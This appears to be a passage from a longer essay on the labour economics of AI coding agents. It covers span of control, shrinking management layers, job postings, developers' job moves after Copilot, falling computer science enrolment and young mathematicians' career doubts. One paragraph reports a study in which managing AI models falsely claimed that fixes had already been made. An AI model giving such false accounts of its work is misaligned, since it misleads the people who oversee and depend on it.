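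Working by hand occasionally might reduce output only slightly. If the programmer in the earlier invented example did so one day in ten, they would finish 19 features over those ten days instead of 20, and their total enjoyment would rise from 100 points to 110.

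## Demand for people who can manage delegated work

When agents are cheap, a programmer who can explain a task clearly and recognise a bad result can put many of them to work. Employers will therefore probably pay more for that ability, at least while agents often need help. But as agents improve, one person can supervise more of them, so a company may need fewer supervisors. In economic models, demand can rise at first and fall later. In 2025 and 2026, a growing share of job postings asked for leadership skills, but companies were advertising far fewer middle-management jobs than in 2022.

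### Leading people and leading AI agents

If skill at managing people carries over to AI, experienced managers already have much of what companies need. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether it does in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, a study of 249 leaders. Each leader worked with six groups of three people and six groups of three AI agents built on GPT-4o. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a leader whose groups consistently did better than expected was probably contributing to their success.

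The groups solved hidden-profile puzzles, in which no member has enough information to find the answer alone. In one puzzle, the group had to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it, with five options for each. Every member got eight clues, four shared with the whole group and four private. Some clues ruled out an option, while others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues by text chat within a time limit and then give each option a probability. If the clues ruled out three options, the right answer was 50% for each of the other two.

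Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Leaders' scores with people and with AI had a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for chance variation in the scores, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Adjusting for differences in skills such as solving puzzles and typing quickly reduced the corrected correlation to 0.69.

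Whether they led people or AI, good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and said "we" and "us" more often, but did not write more words. They also did better on tests of reasoning, reading emotions and assigning workers to tasks. Positive language was associated with better results only in human groups. People who overestimated their performance were more eager to lead both kinds of group, so a company that asks for volunteers to manage agents may not get the best candidates.

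The AI agents in the experiment played human followers who held clues and answered questions but built nothing, so leaders did not have to specify a product or inspect one. The experiment is therefore not yet evidence about managing coding agents. Asking good questions probably helps with coding agents too, but knowledge of the code and the business may matter more. Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to measure how well someone leads people, and the AI version cost $23 per participant instead of $114. They have not yet linked the scores to success in real workplaces. Researchers could test whether the skill carries over to programming by having the same programmers lead people on some features and coding agents on similar ones, then comparing the finished software.

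### Passing hard problems upward

Even if managerial skill carries over, its value depends on how often agents need a manager. Economists usually study this question with the knowledge hierarchy, a model Luis Garicano published in 2000. In this model, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone more knowledgeable. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, call this management by exception and quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." At the online shop, an agent might write the spreadsheet feature and ask the programmer only how to treat refunds.

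Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that can work on their own. The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows:

- If it knows about as much as the workers did before AI, it takes over routine work and the most knowledgeable people supervise it. Some human workers then move up to help the remaining workers with hard problems.
- If it knows about as much as the people who used to solve the hard problems, workers can ask the AI for help. The least knowledgeable of the human problem-solvers then move back into routine work.

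The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. Demand for an average manager's expertise rises only while AI is closer to a worker than to a manager. The model also assumes that anyone with more knowledge can solve every problem that someone with less knowledge can. This assumption fits coding agents poorly, because an agent may know more than the programmer about code but less about the business.

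### How many agents one person can supervise

Garicano's model implies a limit on the span of control, the number of people or agents that one person can supervise well. *The Turing Valley* (2024) gives the standard rule that a manager can handle 1/*c* referred problems if each takes a fraction *c* of the manager's time. For agents, the limit is the supervision time available in a day divided by the time each agent needs.

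Suppose a programmer has six hours a day for supervision. If each agent needs 30 minutes, the programmer can supervise 12 agents, and if each needs ten minutes, 36. An agent might need less time because it asks for help less often or because each problem takes less time to solve. The table assumes that each request takes ten minutes, and the last column adds five minutes for the programmer to remember what the agent was doing. (These numbers are invented.)

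| Requests per agent per day | Supervision per agent | Agents per programmer | With five minutes to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 36 | 24 |

The real limit is even lower, because several requests can arrive at once. If three agents need help at the same time, two have to wait, and a programmer with no spare time never catches up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that the best number of agents per programmer depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters compared with cost. The shop might accept 36 agents per programmer for prototypes but only a few for payment code.

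Better tools can raise the limit by making it easier to switch between agents. The developers who tested the program built by Long and colleagues said they could comfortably supervise more sessions with it than without.

### Engineers who run dozens of agents

Reports of how many agents engineers run vary widely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* describes engineers experimenting with several at once, including one at Anthropic who had a few running during an interview. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), the writer Patrick McKenzie says two or three were about the most he could sensibly run by hand. In *250,000 Lines of Code/Week*, Bronsdon (2026) interviews a vice-president at the chip company AMD who runs 10 to 12. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) reports that engineers on one team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) may have up to 50.

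An engineer who has six hours a day to supervise 50 agents can give each about seven minutes. That is enough only if the agents rarely need help or if other agents do much of the supervising. The AWS team has agents that plan, write, review and fix code. Its head of engineering, Kathy Kam, says the engineers also put more work into planning, because otherwise an agent may produce something that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else".

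Some engineers put an AI in charge of the other agents. McKenzie now uses an investment fund's internal program, Grimm, which runs from two to more than 100 agents that can exchange messages. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) describes building a program with seven agents, one of which coordinated the others. The project lasted 78 hours and took 20 to 24 hours of Zehentleitner's time. If the agents worked around the clock, Zehentleitner spent 6.2 to 7.4 hours a day on them, or 53 to 63 minutes per agent. At that rate, someone with six hours a day could supervise about six agents, even with an AI coordinator.

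Most of the largest figures come from people with a financial interest in agents. AWS sells Kiro, the product Kam's team builds and uses. McKenzie discloses consulting for the fund behind Grimm, which has a large stake in Anthropic. In InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), an OpenAI engineer describes engineers as managers of agents and says his team built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code. Microsoft, which also sells agents, predicted in 2025 that workers would become "agent bosses". These companies have first-hand experience, but they benefit if customers believe everyone will soon manage a team of agents.

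Surveys suggest smaller numbers. In Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today*, the median respondent reported five agents. The average was 10.7 because a few gave very high answers, including one of 256. Temporal is a software vendor too, and it appears to have asked how many agents the respondent's team was running, so the number per engineer may be lower. Stack Overflow found that daily use was more common among people with several specialised agents (85%) than among those with a single agent (54%), but this doesn't show how many agents each person had.

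### When better agents mean fewer supervisors

The same calculation gives the number of supervisors a company needs. The number of agents is multiplied by the supervision time each needs per day, then divided by the time one supervisor has per day. If 1,200 agents each need 30 minutes and each supervisor has six hours, the company needs 100 supervisors. If the agents improve and need only ten minutes each, it needs 34. To keep all 100 busy, it would have to run 3,600 agents.

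Whether the company runs that many depends on its customers. Suppose a supervisor costs $60 an hour and computing costs $10 a day per agent. When supervision falls from 30 minutes to ten, the daily cost of an agent halves from $40 to $20. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers, they have to buy three times as much at half the price to keep the supervisors busy. This requires an elasticity of demand of about 1.6. If computing were free, the cost would fall by two thirds and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. So when computing makes up more of the cost, demand for supervisors is more likely to fall as agents improve. (These numbers are invented.)

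A good supervisor may become more valuable even as companies need fewer supervisors. Someone who needs a fifth less time per agent than a colleague can supervise 15 agents when the colleague supervises 12. If agents improve enough for the colleague to supervise 36, the better supervisor can supervise 45. The gap grows from three agents to nine, though each agent's work may sell for less by then.

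AI mistakes that look convincing could keep demand for experts high for longer. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such mistakes to Garicano's model, so people with relevant knowledge have to check the AI's work. As AI improves, the number of human workers per expert in the model first falls and then rises. At first, AI takes over workers' tasks, so firms need fewer workers but about as many experts. Later, the remaining workers are more skilled and pass fewer problems to experts, so firms need fewer experts too.

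In an invented example, a firm with 100 workers and ten experts might first cut the workers to 60 and keep all the experts, which leaves six workers per expert. Later it might have 50 workers and four experts, or 12.5 workers per expert. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that cut management layers too early may lack the experts they need to check work and handle difficult cases.

The early stage fits two studies that Xu and colleagues cite. One found that after 2022, early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. In the other, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters but kept about as many senior staff. Neither study shows that the senior staff spent their time checking AI.

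AI could also take over part of the manager's job. Free access to Copilot reduced project management as a share of open-source maintainers' activity, so AI doesn't always add coordination work. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tests whether an expensive model can plan and review the work of a cheaper one. When the managing models could read the project's files, they tended to output false claims that the fix had already been made, instead of an analysis of the problem. Mistakes like this are a reason to keep a person in charge, but newer models may make fewer of them. A programmer who could supervise 12 AI managers, each handling ten agents, would be responsible for 120 agents.

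### Decisions that nobody can cheaply try out

How far the number of managers falls depends on whether some decisions always need a person. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models AI as capital that a firm can accumulate, like machinery, to reduce the time managers spend on each worker. AI can take over routine coordination, such as tracking progress, but a manager still has to make important decisions when the firm can't cheaply test the alternatives first.

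Kam's team at AWS makes a similar distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", decisions that are hard to reverse. At the shop, agents could build two layouts for the spreadsheet and the programmer could pick one after seeing both. Changing how the shop stores every refund is harder to undo, so a person would probably want to think about it before the agents start.

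In Farach's model, the share of a manager's time that each worker needs is

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*),

where *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI, *γ* is how effectively it reduces routine coordination, and *f* is the part that AI can't remove, which Farach calls the floor. The manager's span is 1/*c*. With more AI, the span approaches 1/*f*, or grows without limit if *f* is zero.

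The table applies some of Farach's illustrative values (*c*₀ = 0.3, *γ* = 1, and a floor of either 0.06 or zero) to a firm with 400 workers. Managers need managers too, so a firm with *N* workers and a span of *S* needs *N*/*S* managers, *N*/*S*² managers above them, and so on, for a total of about *N*/(*S* − 1).

| Amount of AI (*K*) | Span with a floor | Managers with a floor | Span without a floor | Managers without a floor |
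|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 171 | 3.3 | 171 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 44 | 20.0 | 21 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 36 | 36.7 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 16.7 | 26 | Unlimited | 0 |

The number of managers falls in both cases, but it never reaches zero when there is a floor. The calculation keeps the number of workers fixed, so it leaves out any extra work that easier coordination would make worthwhile. Farach also considers a firm with a fixed pool of managers. If AI makes many new tasks possible, these managers may be too busy with important decisions to take them all on, leaving some undone.

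The model also predicts that if more skilled managers save more time with AI, they can take on larger teams sooner and earn more. The others eventually catch up if every manager has the same floor, but differences in managers' floors lead to lasting differences in pay. With Farach's illustrative numbers, a manager who needs half as much time for important decisions ends up with a team twice as large and about 57% more pay. In some cases, inequality between managers rises above its long-run level before falling back to it.

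These predictions depend on assumptions about pay and team sizes, and nobody has measured the floors in real firms. The current version corrects an earlier claim that a floor would not change the main results. Farach, who works at Microsoft but writes in a personal capacity, models people managing people. The same reasoning may apply to someone supervising agents, but Farach says this needs a separate test. Researchers could measure whether supervisors keep spending the same amount of time per agent on important decisions when agents take over more routine work.

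In other models too, AI can reduce the number of managers but doesn't always do so. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), AI reduces the layers of management if a firm can remove a layer without raising its total costs, including the cost of risk. A firm might therefore keep middle managers who catch expensive mistakes, even if AI could do most of their work for less.

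### Job postings, manager numbers and pay

Employers ask for leadership skills in a growing share of job postings. Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) reports that the share in the US is over 36%. The number of these postings fell by 8% in a year, but other postings fell by 20%, which implies that the share rose from about 33%. It rose most for middle-management jobs, and it rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI.

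Postings that asked for leadership also offered about 40% more pay than others at the same seniority, up from almost no difference between 2022 and mid-2023. The value of a skill seldom changes that quickly, so part of the increase may come from changes in which jobs companies advertise. Revelio Labs suggests that AI has increased the need for oversight and coordination, and that firms become more selective when they hire less. Its measure covers managing and mentoring people, so it can't show whether employers wanted someone to manage AI agents.

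Quartz, also using data from Revelio Labs, reports that US job postings for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022. The number of people in these jobs seems to have fallen much less. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management*, a press release, cites an analysis of employment records in which managerial positions fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025. Postings measure hiring, which companies can stop without dismissing anyone.

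Agents became established only in late 2024 and early 2025, so they can't have caused most of these declines. The April 2022 peak also came during a hiring boom. In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no reduction in total postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI. They did not look at particular occupations, so AI could still have reduced demand for managers while raising demand for other workers.

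Direct evidence on company structure gives more reason to expect fewer managers. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map the layers of more than 3,100 US public companies. The companies had ten layers on average, and tended to have fewer after adopting AI. AI may not be the cause, since a company that is reorganising may adopt AI and remove layers at the same time.

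Software that reduces the need for supervision may also reduce demand for managers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied earlier workplace software that helps colleagues share plans and follow each other's progress, so they need less supervision. Companies that adopted it hired fewer managers relative to non-managers and required fewer skills of those managers. Agents differ because they add work that someone has to supervise, but agents that supervise themselves could have a similar effect.

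Many business leaders expect to need fewer managers. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 775 leaders by The Conference Board, a business research group. In the survey, 38% expected fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, but only 4% expected fewer top executives. Asked which skills leaders will need, 40% chose keeping up with AI and knowing when human judgement should override it. In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals (Fortune, 2026), about 41% said their company had cut management layers in the previous year.

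Few employers advertise for people whose main job is to manage agents. Hatton and Lowney, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, counted more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that mentioned agent-related skills, with a median salary of $153,000, compared with $125,000 for information technology jobs in general. Most of these jobs involved building agents, and titles such as "AI orchestrator" were exceptions. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that postings mentioning agent-related skills made up 0.23% of all postings in 2025, up from 0.06% in 2024.

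The small number doesn't mean few people manage agents at work. Hatton and Lowney point out that email was once a special skill and is now part of almost every office job. If the same happens with agents, companies will expect programmers to supervise them without changing their job titles or necessarily paying them more. Much of the change would then not appear in job postings. A better measure would be whether people who supervise agents well earn more than colleagues in the same job who supervise them badly.

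Meanwhile, managers who supervise people have less time for each of them. An April 2026 article in Fortune argues that a manager with 12 staff can't coach each one as much as a manager with six. If companies remove managers because agents take over coordination, junior staff may get less help learning the judgement they need to supervise agents.

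## Whether people change projects, jobs or careers

Programmers might change projects, move to another company or leave programming because they dislike supervising agents, or because they enjoy the work but doubt that anyone will pay for it in ten years. AI assistants have probably affected which employers some programmers work for, and many students and young researchers are reconsidering their careers. Most of this evidence fits worries about jobs at least as well as a loss of enjoyment.

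The two motives are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same decision. Suppose a doctoral student values an academic job at 80 points, 50 of them for the enjoyment of the work, and has a 40% chance of getting one. Trying for that job is worth 32 points on average, and a job the student could take in industry is worth 28. If AI lowers the chance to 30%, trying is worth 24 points and the student leaves. If AI instead halves the enjoyment, trying is worth 22 points and the student also leaves. Restoring the old chance of a job would change the first decision but not the second. (These numbers are invented.)

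### What developers at public companies did after Copilot

Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, followed developers at US public companies for 18 months before and after Copilot's general launch in June 2022. The sample included 26,026 GitHub accounts whose owners could add code directly to their company's open-source projects.

Ye used the programming languages each developer had written in before Copilot's preview to estimate how much Copilot could help them. ChatGPT rated each language from 0 to 1 for how useful AI coding tools were for writing it. Python scored 1 and Stata, a statistics language, scored 0.5, so a developer who had written three quarters of their code in Python and the rest in Stata would score 0.875. Ye then compared the highest-scoring quarter of developers, the "exposed" group, with everyone else before and after the launch.

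Exposed senior developers (those with older GitHub accounts) became 1.67 percentage points more likely to contribute code to a company project in a given month. For juniors, the increase was only 0.28 points and could easily be due to chance. By contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues found that open-source maintainers with newer accounts increased their coding most. Ye points out that accounts in that study were about two years old on average, compared with more than seven in this one, so most of those maintainers had similar reasons to build a reputation. But that doesn't explain why they coded more, unless running a popular project had already given them a reputation.

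Ye concludes that juniors moved towards creative work instead. The evidence for this is indirect, because exposed juniors did not start more new projects than before, but the projects they did start seem to have been better. Projects from exposed all-junior teams were worth 14% more to the company, judging by its share price in the three days after release, and more developers copied them to build on. Replacing one junior with a senior in a team of five lowered the value by about 12%. But a company's share price can move for many reasons in three days, and neither of Ye's two measures of originality showed a clear increase for all-junior teams.

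### Why juniors might put less effort into routine code

Developers contribute to open-source projects partly to show other employers what they can do. Once AI can write competent code, such code is weaker evidence of a developer's ability. Ye models an outside employer who combines a developer's existing reputation with evidence from routine code and creative work. The employer gives routine code the weight

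*α*₁ = *τ*₁ / (*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + *τ*ᵣ),

where *τ*₁, *τ*₂ and *τ*ᵣ are the precision of the evidence from routine code, creative work and reputation. Precision is high when evidence contains little random error. AI lowers *τ*₁, because the employer can't tell how much of the code's quality came from the developer.

In an invented example, routine code and creative work both have a precision of 1 before AI, and AI lowers the precision of routine code to 0.25. Reputation has a precision of 1 for a junior and 8 for a senior.

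| Weight the employer gives to | Junior, before AI | Junior, with AI | Senior, before AI | Senior, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 33% | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| Creative work | 33% | 44% | 10% | 11% |

The junior now has much less to gain from an impressive record of routine code. The senior loses little, because employers already rely mostly on the senior's reputation. Copilot also makes an hour of coding more productive, which gives both a reason to code more. In Ye's model, seniors do code more, but juniors can end up coding less because it does less for their reputation.

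The developers in this model choose tasks based on pay, reputation and effort, not enjoyment. A junior developer might therefore choose creative work even if they would enjoy routine coding more.

The languages developers used give the theory some support. Exposed seniors wrote more code in both familiar and new languages, while exposed juniors wrote more only in new ones. Ye argues that neither group has a track record in a new language, so both have similar reasons to show what they can do in it. Exposed juniors also contributed less to projects they worked on alone, perhaps because employers trust code more when colleagues have reviewed it. Enjoyment doesn't easily explain the drop in solo work, since people usually have the most freedom when working alone. But it could help explain the increase in code in new languages, because some people enjoy learning them. Enjoyment is not among the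 four other explanations Ye considers.

### Moves to other employers

Ye matched 12,858 of the developers to their LinkedIn profiles. On average, about 4% changed employer in any quarter. After Copilot's launch, exposed juniors became 1.44 percentage points more likely to do so, which is about a third of that average. There was no such effect for seniors or for moves within a company. The result for moves within a company fits Ye's theory, because a developer's own employer doesn't need public code to judge their ability.

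Exposed juniors who had started a project for their employer before Copilot launched became 1.00 percentage points more likely per quarter to move to a more senior job elsewhere. The other exposed juniors became 0.59 points more likely to move to a less senior one. This suggests that a record of creative work became more valuable. Because Ye grouped the juniors by what they had done before the launch, the result doesn't show whether those who turned to creative work afterwards gained from it.

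The study can't show how many of these developers wanted to leave, because Ye reports changes of employer and seniority but doesn't separate resignations from layoffs. A move to a more senior job doesn't necessarily involve managing people. The "juniors" were mostly developers with several years of experience, so people in their first job may have behaved differently. Ye also notes that developers may try harder to impress other employers in open-source projects than in private code, which few outsiders see. The data end in 2023, before agents were common.

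### Interest rates and hiring cuts

Copilot's launch came three months after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from close to zero. By mid-2023, its main rate was above 5%. Higher rates matter for programmers because companies often pay them now to build products that earn money years later. Suppose a project costs $1 million in programmers' pay today and will bring in $1.2 million in three years. If the company discounts future income at 1% a year, that income is worth about $1.16 million today and the project goes ahead. At 7%, it is worth about $980,000, and the company cancels the project. (These numbers are invented.)

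Many technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A programmer who left the industry in 2023 may have left because of a layoff or a long job search, whatever they thought of AI.

Ye partly addresses this problem by comparing job moves among developers at the same company in the same quarter. A hiring freeze that affected everyone equally would not produce a difference between exposed and other developers. But a company might have cut more deeply in teams that used Python or JavaScript, and those developers would then have moved more often for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

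### Fewer computer science students

Fewer US students are choosing computer science. In spring 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences fell by 8.4% at four-year institutions and 11.2% at two-year colleges, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects grew by 1.3%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The previous autumn, undergraduate enrolment in the subject at four-year institutions had fallen to about 606,000, which was 8.1%, or about 53,000 students, lower than a year earlier, according to the organisation's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 14.0%.

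The fall in computer science enrolment is unlikely to be part of a general move away from college. Total enrolment rose by 0.2% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in master's programmes fell sharply, however. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists limits on federal graduate loans, the cost of study and uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the pressures on enrolment.

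Fear of a weak job market is a more likely reason for the decline than lost enjoyment, since most people choosing a degree have never worked as programmers. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* also attributes the decline to students expecting fewer jobs. Some may have chosen engineering instead, where enrolment grew in spring 2026. However, enrolment figures don't show why students chose a subject. A student who has heard that programmers now spend their days checking AI's work might choose another subject even if jobs were plentiful.

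Among bachelor's students in the ten most popular fields, those in computer science are also the least likely to stay in college. Of those who started in autumn 2024, 85.0% returned for a second autumn, compared with 93.1% in engineering. The computer science rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than for students who started two years earlier. These figures count all students who returned to college, so they don't show how many switched from computer science to another subject.

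MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), surveyed more than 1,000 people at the university in November 2025, including 659 undergraduates, and reported that AI had "moderately impacted" choices of major and career. The effect could be to draw people to computing or to turn them away from it.

### What young mathematicians say about staying

Mathematicians have given the most detailed answers about both jobs and enjoyment. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

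Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more of the results:

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a permanent academic job because of AI | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research because of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

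More people expected a harder job search than disliked using AI, but this doesn't mean fear matters more. Someone can enjoy using AI and still lose interest in a problem that an AI might solve next month. Brandenberger and colleagues deliberately published little analysis, so readers can't tell whether the people who disliked using AI were the ones who had become less likely to stay.

One question came closer to isolating the work itself, asking whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task became "proof digestion", which means helping others understand computer-checked proofs, such as by giving talks and writing surveys. More than half said they would rather leave, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). When asked what they liked best about mathematics, respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating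 beauty, with solving problems third. Explaining proofs should still offer some of that understanding, so many respondents seem to want to reach it through their own work.

Even this question doesn't fully separate enjoyment from fear. Some respondents doubted that anyone would pay for proof digestion on a large scale, which may have affected their answers. Another said they might leave, both because they enjoyed "the 'maximum AI' version of mathematics" less than their usual work and because they thought refusing to use AI so heavily would make them slightly harder to hire.

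Their written answers show differences like those among programmers. One person had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions but missed the struggle of finding them. Another was relaxed about AI taking over research because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." A third had been sent AI-generated proofs to check by several professors and found this insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

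Lost enjoyment could matter more in mathematics than in programming. One respondent thought that most mathematicians could have earned more in another career but loved mathematics. If they accept lower pay because they enjoy the work, losing that enjoyment would remove a main reason to stay. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) similarly argues that nobody would stay in the profession if they didn't find the process satisfying.

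The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal check and not a rigorous study. A fall in the chance of staying from 90% to 85% also counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, written before the survey, found that many of more than 20 mathematicians were optimistic about AI's near-term effect on their own work. Some of them were prominent professors, who have less reason to fear for their jobs. But almost all the survey responses came before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, so opinions may have become more negative since.

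### Whether lost enjoyment alone makes people leave

None of this evidence shows that losing enjoyment, by itself, makes many people leave their jobs or careers. Ye recorded moves without asking about enjoyment, and the mathematicians described only what they might do. Personal accounts like Smith's can't show how many programmers resign because they miss writing code.

Tenured mathematicians could provide a better test. AI is changing their research too, but they are unlikely to lose their jobs. If those who enjoy research less begin to retire early or change careers more often than their colleagues, fear of unemployment would be an unlikely explanation. For programmers, researchers could measure enjoyment and job security before a company introduces agents, then follow the same people for several years and ask those who resign why they left.

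### Which other occupations people can enter

AI can also change which occupations are open to people who want to leave their jobs. Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt model this in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, each occupation consists of tasks that require different skills. Workers choose occupations partly according to their skills, and gain new skills as they work. AI can do a task itself (automation), make workers better at it (augmentation), or reduce the skill it requires (simplification).

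Simplification lets people compete for jobs they previously couldn't do. Suppose an adviser in the online shop's customer service team earns $180 a day. The adviser knows how refunds work but could produce only $100 worth of software a day without AI. With an agent, this rises to $220, so programming becomes the better-paid choice. An experienced programmer's output rises from $400 to $440. If many advisers then become programmers and the price of software falls by 15%, the adviser earns $187 and the programmer $374. (These numbers are invented, and assume that people earn the value of what they produce.)

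The adviser might change careers without disliking customer service or fearing for that job. The programmer is more productive than before but earns less, and may consider leaving even if they enjoy working with agents. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI raises average wages and reduces wage inequality, and that simplification accounts for the fall in inequality. Simplification may also help the programmer move into another field, such as data analysis or design, though newcomers would push down pay there too.
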